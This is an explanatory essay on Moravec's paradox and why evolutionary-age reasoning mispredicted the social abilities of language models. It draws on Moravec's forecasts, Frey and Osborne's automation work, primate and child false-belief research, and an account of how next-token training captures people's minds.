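# Why evolutionary-age reasoning mispredicted the social skill of language models

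## Moravec's argument that the oldest skills are the hardest for machines

Moravec's paradox is the observation that adult reasoning tasks, such as playing chess or proving theorems, are easier for machines than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described the pattern in the 1980s, as did Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and other artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. Moravec thought the pattern arose because a skill is harder to reproduce in a machine the longer natural selection has refined it, and selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract reasoning for hardly any time. This evolutionary-age argument extends an observation about the robots of the 1970s and 1980s into a forecast of which abilities machines will acquire early and which late.

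Moravec applied this argument to social skill. In *Hans Moravec* (1997), an interview for the American science television programme NOVA, the interviewer asked whether a robot might one day understand a terrorist's psychology better than a human does. Moravec replied that it ultimately would, but that this was 40 or 50 years away, which means between 2037 and 2047. He named two abilities that robots would probably match last, dealing with the physical world and social interaction. He included social interaction because people had "lived in tribes forever" and had always needed to judge what the rest of the tribe intended and would probably do.

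The social half of this forecast failed first in text. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by repeating such predictions. By 2023 language models could hold conversations that people found apt, tactful and persuasive, at least fourteen years before the earliest date Moravec had given and without a robot's body. Social fluency is the ability to converse in this way, whatever goes on inside the speaker. Moravec, however, wrote about judging intent and probable behaviour, which is social reading, the ability to infer what people feel, want or intend from their words, faces, voices or movements. A program might talk well but read people badly, so how wrong Moravec was depends partly on which ability is used to judge his forecast.

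### Why an old skill should be a hard one

Moravec's observation grew out of long disappointment with robots. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that programs could interact with the world directly. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled the results as a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. He rated the robot programs well below a six-month-old child. The gap remained when he wrote. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but they needed someone to type in the moves, and the only robots available to move the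 pieces were complicated and unreliable.

The best-known statement of this point is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He gave an evolutionary explanation in a 1991 essay. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Nobody admires these abilities because every human and most animals have them. The kind of rational thought chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised for the job. Moravec thought that people are bad at it in absolute terms and had failed to notice only because they had no competition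 until recently.

A common compact version of the argument has three steps:

1. The difficulty of reverse-engineering a human skill is roughly proportional to the time the skill has been evolving in animals.
2. The oldest human skills are largely unconscious, and so they seem effortless to us.
3. Skills that seem effortless should therefore be hard to engineer, while skills that cost us effort need not be.

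Lists of the old skills usually include judging people's motivations, along with recognising a face and catching a ball, while lists of the new ones include mathematics, logic and games.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 1, which needs a mechanism because age alone doesn't make a skill hard to copy. The mechanism is that selection keeps small improvements and adds others to them, so after long enough an animal has machinery that does its job very economically and without conscious attention. This machinery is hard for an engineer to copy because it is both large and hidden. People cannot report how they recognise a face, for example, so there is no recipe to write down. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared conscious thought to ripples on a deep pool, with a few bits of data crossing the surface and billions of noisy neural signals underneath. He wrote that reasoning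 programs were superb at tasks people could consciously explain but became unwieldy when researchers applied them to anything deeper.

Both problems are real, but age is only a proxy for them. Ege Erdil proposes an amendment in an essay for the research group Epoch AI, noting that a skill could be ancient and still have faced little selection. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody ever properly tested the underlying pattern.

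### Pricing the machinery

Moravec did try to put a number on how much work the old machinery does. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs performed similar operations. The calculation in Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, goes as follows. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina delivers roughly ten such reports per patch every second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to make one comparable detection. Multiplying these gives

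1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of it works as hard as the retina does, matching the whole takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Robotics researchers had spent the decades before 1990 on computers of about 1 MIPS.

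Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is uncertain. It rose a hundredfold in about twenty years, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the 1970s it was one trillion operations per second, based on a count of switching events in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got a hundred trillion. These changes had a limited effect on his predicted dates because he believed that computing power at a given price was by then doubling every year. At that pace, a tenfold error shifts a date by a little over three years.

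Moravec's estimate shows how uneven human abilities look when compared with a computer's. In his 1991 essay, he put the average computer a million times ahead of people at arithmetic, about level with them in narrow areas of rational thought, and a million times behind in perception, movement and everyday common sense.

Moravec had much less support for placing social skill at the far end of this scale. He told NOVA that social intuition probably uses close to the full power of the brain, along with a great deal of special knowledge, some of it inborn and some learned in growing up. This gave a second reason, apart from its evolutionary age, to expect machines to acquire it last, because it would need the biggest computers. But the guess about social intuition rests on no measurement. For detecting edges, one could compare the retina with a program by counting the program's instructions.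 Nobody had a comparable circuit for judging a stranger's intentions, or a program to compare it with. The remark about knowledge learned in growing up has held up better, since a machine might conceivably learn whatever a child can learn about people.

### From evolutionary time to calendar time

The evolutionary-age argument yields a schedule for machine skills if evolutionary time can be converted into engineering time. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, justified such a conversion by supposing that nature ran its experiments at a roughly steady rate and that a steady engineering effort could do the same. He then compared the largest nervous systems in the fossil record with the memory of large computers. Wormlike animals with a few hundred neurons lived over 570 million years ago, and computers with a few hundred bits of storage date from around 1940. Early fish with perhaps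 100,000 neurons appeared about 470 million years ago, and computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955. Apes with twenty billion neurons appeared about 30 million years ago, and by 2000 some personal computers held tens of billions of bits. On this comparison, computers grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, which makes engineering ten million times faster.

In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) derived the same rate from the behaviour of robots. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. If evolutionary time roughly measures engineering difficulty, the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry should take robots about 35 more years, until around 2038. He checked this against computing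 power, estimating that the personal computers of 2003 were 100,000 times too weak to match a brain and that 20 or 30 more years of growth would close the gap.

The calculation is at least coherent as a forecast for whole robots, but not when one applies the same rate to single skills, as one might after reading step 1 of the compact argument. Moravec himself gave the ages as under 100,000 years for abstract reasoning and, in *Ripples and Puddles*, "several million years" for the social instincts of our hominid ancestors.

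| Stretch of evolution | Length | Engineering time at ten million years per year |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems to guppy-like brains | 200 million years | 20 years (this sets the rate) |
| Guppy-like brains to human brains | 350 million years | 35 years |
| Hominid social instincts | say 5 million years | 6 months |
| Abstract reasoning | under 100,000 years | under 4 days |

The first theorem-proving program dates from 1956, and a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. Chess alone, one narrow piece of reasoning, therefore took about forty years, some four thousand times the four days the table gives for reasoning. One can defend Moravec by saying that the rate applies only to a complete mind, in which each new ability rests on everything evolution built before it, and he probably meant it that way. But then the arithmetic can't be used to estimate how hard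 an individual skill is, and the argument supports at most a ranking, with machines acquiring old skills late and new ones early.

Moravec's ranking of skills by age does not clearly place social skill. By his own dating, the social instincts are perhaps a hundredth as old as perception and movement, so on age alone they should have been far easier for machines, much closer to chess than to walking. But in the NOVA interview he grouped them with perception and movement, and described both as matters of life and death for most of our evolution. Which description is right depends on how much of human mind-reading one counts as specifically human, a question on which biologists and psychologists have evidence.

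### Robots in rooms

There is another reason why social skill came late in Moravec's schedule, and it runs against the evolutionary-age argument. He expected robots to repeat the order of evolution. They would get perception and movement first, then learning, then a model of the world with people in it, and general reasoning at the end. In this sequence the oldest skills arrive first. Reasoning programs existed already, of course, but he thought them empty until somebody could connect them to a machine that perceived things. The schedule in *Robots, After All* has four generations:

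| Generation | Animal comparison | Computing power | Expected date | Main new ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 10,000 MIPS | about 2020 | Simple chores, by fixed program |
| Second | Mouse | 300,000 MIPS | within about 30 years | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | Monkey | 10 million MIPS | within about 40 years | Mental rehearsal, including models of people |
| Fourth | Human | 300 million MIPS | possibly within 50 years | Abstraction and general reasoning |

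Moravec's third generation of robots would try out their actions in a simulation before performing them. The simulation would have to include psychology, meaning the goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences of people and other robots. In Moravec's example, a robot asked why there were candles on the table would consult its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and answer truthfully that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners and it liked to please its owner. Counting from 2003, such robots would arrive in about 2043. The date had slipped since his earlier forecasts, as in 1991 he had placed robots that model their world between 2020 and 2030, and the decade-long generations he described to NOVA put robots with a model of human moods at about 2030.

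Most of what the third generation would need is what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict what they will do. The standard test is a false-belief task, which checks whether someone can predict the action of a person who believes something untrue. In the best-known example, a girl named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, another girl, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The person being tested is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

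Sally will look in the basket, where she left the marble. Children younger than about four tend to say she will look in the box, because that is where the marble is. To answer correctly, a child has to distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is, and use her belief to predict where she will look. The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had not moved the marble, a child who knew nothing about minds could have answered correctly by saying where the marble was.

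The story requires only a prediction. Deliberately changing Sally's beliefs takes a further ability, planning theory of mind, which means acting in order to change what another agent believes or wants. A child uses it to tell Sally about the box, or to distract her from the box and keep the marble. Moravec's third-generation robots would have some of this ability, since they would pick actions that made their owners happier, and he expected market pressure to favour robots that did it well. He did not expect them to be devious. He told NOVA that robots would be able to manipulate people only in a more distant future, when they could simulate a human brain in enough detail. Manipulation is a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm if people misuse it or an AI system uses it against people's interests, and Moravec expected it to arrive after nearly everything else.

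Every stage of Moravec's schedule describes a physical robot, not a program that works only with text. The third-generation robot takes an inventory of the furniture, notices from somebody's posture that he is tired or in a hurry, and keeps out of a room because Bob is in there and upset. A chatbot's success therefore weakens the assumption that social skill had to be built on top of perception and movement, but it does not show that Moravec's dates for robots were wrong. He had committed himself to that assumption in *Ripples and Puddles*, where he predicted that reasoning programs would grow more useful but that comprehensive verbal common sense would continue to elude them. He compared robots to shallow puddles that engineers could deepen by pouring, and expressed his doubts about programs that began with words and symbols by asking, "can pools be filled surface down?"

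Moravec was thinking of programs whose knowledge people wrote in by hand. His example was Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to encode common sense as logical statements, which its developers expected to run to more than a hundred million sentences. But in the 1998 chapter he also observed that robot programs by then learned most of their content from examples, and he predicted that large computers at the factory would process big training sets and distil the results into settings that manufacturers could copy into any number of machines. This is close to how companies make and distribute language models today. He expected the training to go into robots, however, and seems not to have considered what a program might learn about people from a very large collection of their ordinary writing.

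### The same forecast on other grounds

One could expect social skill to resist automation without believing the evolutionary-age argument. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to automation, and put 47 percent of employment in the high-risk group. They argued that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated, but that computers were unlikely in the next decade or two to take over work that depended on any of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They measured social intelligence by how much an occupation called for social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

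Frey and Osborne considered text separately, so what happened later is a better test of their forecast than of Moravec's. They wrote that social tasks remained difficult for computers even when the interaction took place only in writing. They cited the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which a judge converses by text with a program and a person at once and has to say which is which. Since 1990 the programs had failed to convince the judges. Their explanation, which did not involve evolution, was that people have a great deal of common-sense information that they find difficult to articulate, and that somebody would have to provide it to an algorithm before it could function in human company.

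The explanation is reasonable, but the same paper also gives reason to doubt it. Frey and Osborne held that, outside their bottlenecks, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task given enough data for pattern recognition. This is close to the data-abundance hypothesis, the claim that AI masters a skill early when large amounts of recorded human performance of it are available for training. People had been recording their social behavior in writing for centuries, and in enormous volume on the internet for two decades. Frey and Osborne exempted social intelligence from their rule because they assumed that the common sense behind it had to be stated explicitly. Novels and forum arguments rarely state the rules of tact, but they are full of people following and breaking those rules, and they show the consequences.

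A language model can use such material without anyone first extracting the rules. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. The training software compares each prediction with the words that follow and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those words more probable. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with examples, human ratings or automatic rewards. Some skills allow checkable feedback, meaning a quick automatic test of whether an output is right, which lets the model improve by trial and error. For instance, a program can check whether a reference that a model cites exists. No such test exists for a letter of condolence, so developers rely on people to say which of two versions is better.

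Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast ten years later in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They explained that they had thought jobs requiring social intelligence were safe because progress in even basic text conversation had been slow. As late as 2012, a chatbot had persuaded a third of the judges in one contest that it was human by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor English. They had also written in 2013 that a computer could make a subtle joke only if it had a store of knowledge comparable to a person's and some way of benchmarking the results. By 2023, they noted, text that would take a thousand human lifetimes to read provided the knowledge, and training on human feedback provided the benchmark.

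Frey and Osborne's revised rule was that if people can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it too. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some of its vendors, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. They still saw a bottleneck to automating work done in person, because trust grows out of long acquaintance and a language model has no body. They also still applied Moravec's paradox to physical work. They explained the slower progress of driverless cars, again without appealing to evolution, by saying that language models had more data to learn from and made mistakes people could put up with. An invented reference in an essay can be corrected, unlike a fatal crash.

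## How old human social skill is

Social skill consists of several abilities of different ages. A person can follow someone's gaze, work out what she wants, realise that she is mistaken, grasp what she means by a remark, or talk her into something. Gaze following may go back hundreds of millions of years, while persuasion through talk cannot be older than language. Moravec reasoned as though social skill were one ability with one age when he expected machines to acquire it late because people had always lived in tribes.

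Behaviour rarely leaves fossils, so biologists date an ability by checking which living species have it. If humans and chimpanzees share one, the simplest explanation is that both inherited it from their last common ancestor, perhaps six or seven million years ago. If orangutans have it too, the date moves back to 13 to 18 million years ago. The monkeys of the Americas split from the line leading to apes 30 to 40 million years ago, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people and animals see minds in moving figures. An ability that these monkeys share with us is therefore probably at least that old. The method can mislead, because separate lineages sometimes evolve the same ability independently. An animal can also act as if it understood minds when it has only learned what other animals' bodies tend to do, and most disputes about apes are over which of the two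 explains their behaviour.

### What others see and want

Gaze following is probably the oldest part of human social skill. *The Matter of Non-Avian Reptile Sentience, and Why It "Matters" to Them*, a review of research on reptiles, lists almost all primates among the animals that attend to another's gaze, along with dolphins, goats, dogs, ravens and red-footed tortoises. The ancestors of mammals and tortoises diverged more than 300 million years ago, but gaze following may be younger than that, because ravens and tortoises may have evolved it independently. An animal can also look where another is looking without supposing that the other sees anything. A common origin is much more likely among primates, which would still make gaze following tens of millions of years old. Reading faces is harder to date, but *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann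 et al., 2017) points out that great apes can at least tell from another's emotional expression which food it prefers.

Research on whether animals understand what others want began with a chimpanzee named Sarah. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who coined the term theory of mind, showed her short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas hung out of reach in one tape and lay outside the bars in others, sometimes with a box in the way, which in one tape held heavy cement blocks. Sarah then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the man solving his problem, for instance by stepping onto a box. Her trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not cue her. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. All three mistakes involved the cement blocks, which a chimpanzee is strong enough not to see as an obstacle.

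Sarah might have been choosing what she would have done herself, without considering what the man knew or wanted. Premack and Woodruff tested this by changing the man in the tape. When it showed Keith, her favourite trainer, she picked the photograph of success in all eight trials. When it showed a man she did not care for, she picked success in two of eight trials and otherwise chose pictures of failure, such as the man falling over the box. So she was not simply putting herself in the actor's place. Still, she was one animal who had spent ten years taking tests five days a week, so her results are weak evidence about chimpanzees in general.

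Thirty years later, the evidence was much better. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) reviewed ten studies of whether chimpanzees understand goals and sixteen of whether they understand what others see and know. Chimpanzees gave up sooner on a person who was unwilling to give them food than on one who was trying but unable to, though the movements looked similar. In another experiment, a human competitor sat in a booth and snatched away any food she saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for. The chimpanzees preferred reaching through an opaque tunnel to reaching through a clear one, and preferred a silent door to a noisy one.

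Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics replied that chimpanzees might have learned rules about behaviour, such as "avoid food that a rival is facing". Call and Tomasello accepted that such a rule could explain almost any single experiment. But they argued that explaining all the experiments would take a separate rule for each, with no evidence that the animals had learned it. They added that the same reasoning would rule out an understanding of goals in human infants, and many of the chimpanzee studies were modelled on infant experiments. Their argument seems right to me for the studies taken together, but each one remains open to doubt.

 

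If chimpanzees understand goals and perception, that understanding is at least six or seven million years old. It may be far older, since marmosets, which are American monkeys, also attribute goals to another marmoset, though not to a moving box.

Call and Tomasello argued that chimpanzees probably do not understand false beliefs. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. Sometimes the dominant animal saw where the food went, sometimes it saw nothing, and sometimes it saw the first hiding place but missed a later move. In the last case, a subordinate that understood the mistake could have predicted that its rival would go to the wrong place. But the subordinates behaved the same way whether the dominant animal was misinformed or had seen nothing. Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees have a "perception–goal psychology" and probably lack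 the human "belief–desire psychology", in which people act on beliefs about the world that may be wrong.

### Whether apes know that others can be wrong

A later experiment, in which apes only had to watch films, challenged that conclusion. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In one film, a person in a King Kong suit steals a man's stone and hides it under one of two boxes while the man watches. After the man leaves, King Kong moves the stone to the other box and then takes it away. The man returns and reaches towards a point midway between the boxes. An ape that expects him to act on his belief should look first at the box where he last saw the stone. Because the stone is gone, the ape can't pick the correct box by looking at the stone's real location.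 In another version, the man sees the stone go under both boxes in turn before he leaves, which rules out a habit of looking at the first hiding place.

Of the 30 apes that watched the film with the boxes, 22 looked at either box as the man reached, and 17 of those looked first at the correct one. If apes looked at random, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 1.6 percent of the time. A companion film, in which King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, gave a weaker result of 20 out of 30, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time. The combined result for the 29 apes that saw both films was much stronger (p = 0.001). Krupenye and colleagues inferred that some understanding of false belief is probably at least as old as the last common ancestor of humans and the other great apes.

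The combined figure makes the finding look firmer than it is. Krupenye and colleagues reported in their supplementary material that when they showed the haystack film to the same apes again, the first looks split 19 to 12, which is well within chance. When they swapped the roles of the man and King Kong, 28 of 41 apes looked at neither haystack. The apes also didn't reliably look at the right place in the practice films, in which the man knew where to search. In the first practice film with the boxes, they split 13 to 13. Perhaps they needed the practice to learn what the man wanted, but the theory doesn't easily explain why apes would predict a mistaken man better than a well-informed one.

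In *Apes Submentalise* (2017), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggests that the apes may not have been thinking about the man at all. He wore a bright green shirt, and when it reappeared, it might have reminded the apes of where the stone was when they last saw green and drawn their eyes there. She calls this submentalising, which means predicting behaviour through general processes of attention and memory that aren't specific to understanding minds. People may do it too. Adults take longer to count the dots on a screen when a cartoon figure there can see a different number. They seem unable to help taking the figure's viewpoint, but Santiesteban and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the figure with an arrow, as Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* recounts.

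Heyes proposed remaking the ape film with coloured shapes instead of actors, and Krupenye, Kano and colleagues did so in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). Of 43 apes, 22 looked at a box, and 14 of those looked first at the one that had held the stone when the green shape left. That is not significantly better than chance, and Krupenye and colleagues took it as evidence against Heyes's explanation. But 14 out of 22 is only three fewer than the original 17 out of 22, and that difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't support her explanation but doesn't rule it out either.

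The apes might also have followed a simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. To test this, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, let 47 apes examine a cloth screen at close quarters. For some apes the cloth was opaque and for others it was see-through, but from a distance the two screens looked the same. All the apes then watched a film in which the man hid behind such a screen while King Kong moved and removed the stone. Only an ape that knew the screen was opaque had reason to think the man had missed this. Kano and colleagues scored each ape as

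(time on the correct box − time on the other box) ÷ (time on both boxes).

Apes with experience of the opaque screen scored higher than the others (p = 0.033), but the two groups did not differ significantly in their first looks, the main measure in 2016 (p = 0.46). A rule that people search where they last saw things therefore probably does not fully explain the apes' behavior, though only the first of these measures supports that conclusion.

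Horschler, MacLean and Santos urged caution about all such results because similar studies of human infants had proved hard to repeat. Kano, Call and Krupenye replied in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests* that the primate results had held up better than the human ones and that macaques had passed too. They conceded that monkeys fail a different kind of test, in which an animal that understands false belief should look longer when someone searches where she has no reason to. Apes probably keep track of what someone last saw, but it is unsettled whether they represent it as a belief.

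### Learning to talk about minds

Studies of human infants raise the same difficulty. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched in a place that did not fit her false belief, and in 2007 Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to where a mistaken person would search. If these findings hold, children track false beliefs years before they can say where Sally will look for her marble. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating Southgate's result, and Kano and colleagues noted that the trouble was worst in the version where the object moves only after the person has left. The infant findings are therefore weak evidence that an understanding of belief is inborn.

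In *The Cultural Evolution of Mind Reading* (2014), Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith offered a way to reconcile early success with late failure. They proposed that infants are born with mechanisms that give accurate expectations about behaviour, and that children learn explicit mind-reading, the kind a person can put into words, from adults, just as they learn to read print. Literate adults use particular areas of the brain to read, though writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built those areas for reading. So the fact that adults also use particular areas to think about other minds doesn't show that selection built those areas for that purpose.

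Deaf children provide some of the best evidence that language matters. Most have hearing parents who don't sign fluently, so the children miss much of the conversation around them. In 2007 Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children between about four and eight years old. Those with hearing parents were late to understand false beliefs, but those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children, so deafness itself cannot be the cause. The delay also appeared on tasks that required little language, so it is less likely that the children understood beliefs and merely misunderstood the question.

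A 2009 study by Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas suggests that these children might not have caught up with age alone, without better language. Deaf Nicaraguans had no shared sign language until new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils created a simple one, and younger pupils made it richer. Pyers and Senghas found that adults who had grown up with the early form used few signs for mental states and did poorly on a false-belief task that needed little language, despite a lifetime of dealing with other people. Over the next two years, some of these adults extended their language, and their understanding of false belief improved with it. The groups were small, but an inborn ability that merely matures with age seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

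Nativists, who hold that the understanding of belief is largely inborn, say such tasks measure more than that understanding. Scott and Baillargeon noted in *How fresh a look?*, their reply to Heyes, that the old view of children under four rested mainly on tasks that require an answer to a direct question. To answer, a child has to hold Sally's belief in mind, set aside her own knowledge of where the marble is, and choose a response, and she may fail at any of these steps. On this view, language helps people use an understanding they already have. Nativists can also ask how a child could learn what "think" means without some prior idea of thinking.

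The nativist reply is strong against the claim that children get the whole idea of belief from conversation. It is weaker against Heyes and Frith's narrower claim that conversation teaches children to reason about beliefs explicitly, because that claim allows for some inborn ability. The Nicaraguan adults had whatever infants are born with, and it was not enough for explicit reasoning about beliefs. If Heyes and Frith are right, explicit mind-reading has almost no evolutionary age in Moravec's sense, because people have refined it by teaching. What people teach through conversation must be at least partly present in what they say to one another.

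### Meaning and persuasion

Understanding what a speaker means takes more than knowing the words. Someone who says a room is cold may want the window closed, and the listener has to infer this from what the speaker knows and wants. The verbal form of this skill is as old as language. Every living human population has language, so language probably predates the deepest splits among those populations, more than 100,000 years ago. Some researchers put its origin at half a million years ago or more.

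Apes show possible forerunners of human social skill. Chimpanzees use visual gestures mostly when their partner is facing them. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reported that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when the human helping them had not seen where it was. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) objected that earlier trials had taught the bonobos that a person who saw the hiding would hand over the food without being asked. The bonobos could have learned when pointing would get them food without thinking about what the person knew. Even if they did think about it, telling an ignorant partner something is easier than working out what a partner means by a hint.

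Deliberate persuasion also has old roots. The chimpanzees that chose the silent door used a simple form of planning theory of mind to keep a competitor from hearing them. But giving someone a reason, flattering her or telling her an elaborate lie requires language, so these kinds of persuasion are no older than language, and written persuasion is at most a few thousand years old.

### The defence that models learned the young parts first

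A defender of Moravec can use these dates to argue that machines acquired social abilities in the order the evolutionary-age argument predicts, with the younger ones first. On this account, language models learned to interpret remarks, discuss beliefs and persuade people, which are all young abilities that people exercise through language. Machines have had more difficulty with faces and voices in live scenes, which call on older abilities. Moravec's mistake, the defender would say, was to treat social skill as a single skill.

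Psychologists drew this distinction long before language models could hold a conversation, so it wasn't invented to save the theory. Premack and Woodruff suggested in 1978 that motives seem "more primitive" than states such as knowledge and belief. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Vonk proposed that the human lineage had added a new system for thinking about minds to an old one for predicting behaviour. Call and Tomasello separated goals from beliefs in 2008, and Heyes and Frith separated inborn expectations from taught reasoning in 2014. Anyone who accepted the evolutionary-age argument could have used this work to predict that machines would discuss beliefs before they could judge the mood of a group.

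Moravec, Frey and Osborne all expected programs to struggle with social skill even in text. The defence therefore supports a version of the argument that Moravec did not hold, one without his assumption that social skill had to be built on perception and movement.

Psychologists also disagree about whether the ability to understand false beliefs is old or recent. If Call and Tomasello were right in 2008, it evolved recently, and a model's success at it fits the argument from evolutionary age. If Krupenye and colleagues are right, some form of it is more than 13 million years old, and the same success may count against the argument. Anyone defending the argument has to choose between these two positions before looking at what the models can do.

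A further difficulty is that the young parts of social skill are mostly the ones that people write down:

| Part of social skill | Probable age | How much of it is in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Following gaze and reading faces | Tens of millions of years | Little beyond descriptions of looks and expressions |
| Tracking what others see and want | At least 6 million years, perhaps over 30 million | A great deal, especially goals |
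| Representing false beliefs | Over 13 million years if apes do it; explicit reasoning may be as young as language | A great deal |
| Inferring what a speaker means | Probably over 100,000 years; forerunners may be older | A great deal |
| Deliberate persuasion in words | No older than language | A great deal |

For most of these parts, the evolutionary-age argument and the data-abundance hypothesis predict the same order, so the success of language models cannot show which is right. Tracking what others want is a useful exception, because the skill is old but novels, letters and arguments are full of examples of it. The evolutionary-age argument predicts that a language model will be worse at questions about people's goals than at questions about their false beliefs, while the data-abundance hypothesis predicts that it will be at least as good at the questions about goals. A defender of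 the evolutionary-age argument could answer that replying to a written question about goals is a recent skill, even if the understanding behind it is old. But by that standard every skill a language model shows is recent, and the argument predicts only that a program trained on text will be good with text.

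## How training on text teaches a model about people

The evolutionary-age argument, like Moravec's estimate from the retina, assumes that engineers have to rebuild the brain's machinery. On that assumption, an engineer who wants a machine to recognise an insincere apology would first have to find out how people recognise one, and people can't explain how they do it.

In pretraining, developers fit a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to text that people have written, including many apologies and the replies to them. Nobody needs to know how the people who replied judged the apologies. There only need to be enough replies, and they need to depend on how sincere the apologies were in a way that a large program can pick up. How long natural selection worked on the ability to judge sincerity does not directly affect either condition.

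Training by imitation still has to find a computation that produces suitable replies. But it corrects the model at every word, whereas natural selection tests an animal's genes only through its survival and offspring. The computation needn't resemble the brain's, and it may match people closely on the things they write about but go wrong elsewhere, because nothing in the training text would expose the difference.

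### Predicting where Sally will look

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Call the tokens of a text x₁, x₂, and so on up to x_T, and call the model's parameters θ. At each position t, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, using only the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts θ to reduce the loss

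L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to T.

The loss is the average surprise at the token that came next. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

During training, a model learns about people only through the text. Suppose the training text contains versions of the story of Sally's marble, which all include the words "Sally comes back and looks for her marble in the". In half of them, Sally is away when Anne moves the marble, and the next word is "basket". In the other half, Sally watches the move, and the next word is "box". The table compares three imaginary models, each of which assigns 10 percent of its probability to other words.

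| What the model's prediction depends on | Probability of the right word if Sally was away | Probability of the right word if Sally watched | Average loss on that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly where the marble really is | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Only that the story mentions two places | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| What Sally saw | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

A model that ignores whether Sally saw the move has to make the same prediction in both versions, so its loss here cannot fall below 0.80. The loss can fall further only if training changes the parameters so that the model keeps information about what Sally saw until it predicts the word.

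In a single story, tracking what each character knows may help a model predict only one word better. But what characters know also affects the next words when someone is surprised, tells a lie, keeps a secret or asks a question, so a model that tracks it will predict all of these slightly better. Over trillions of tokens, these small improvements add up. But shortcuts also improve prediction. If writers mostly use "she thinks" when she is wrong, a model can do better on average by favouring the mistaken answer whenever the word "thinks" appears, without working out what anyone saw.

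### What people write down about one another

Fiction is an unusually good record of minds because a narrator can report both what a character thinks and what she does about it, which in real life people can observe only in themselves. Dialogue and forum threads show how people took a remark, including when they took it badly. On advice pages, someone describes a quarrel, and strangers guess at the motives of people they have never met, often disagreeing. People who argue in writing try to anticipate what an opponent believes. People who gossip explain an absent person's conduct, usually by what she wanted or didn't know. Hardly any of these writers meant to teach psychology, but what they wrote depends throughout on how people think.

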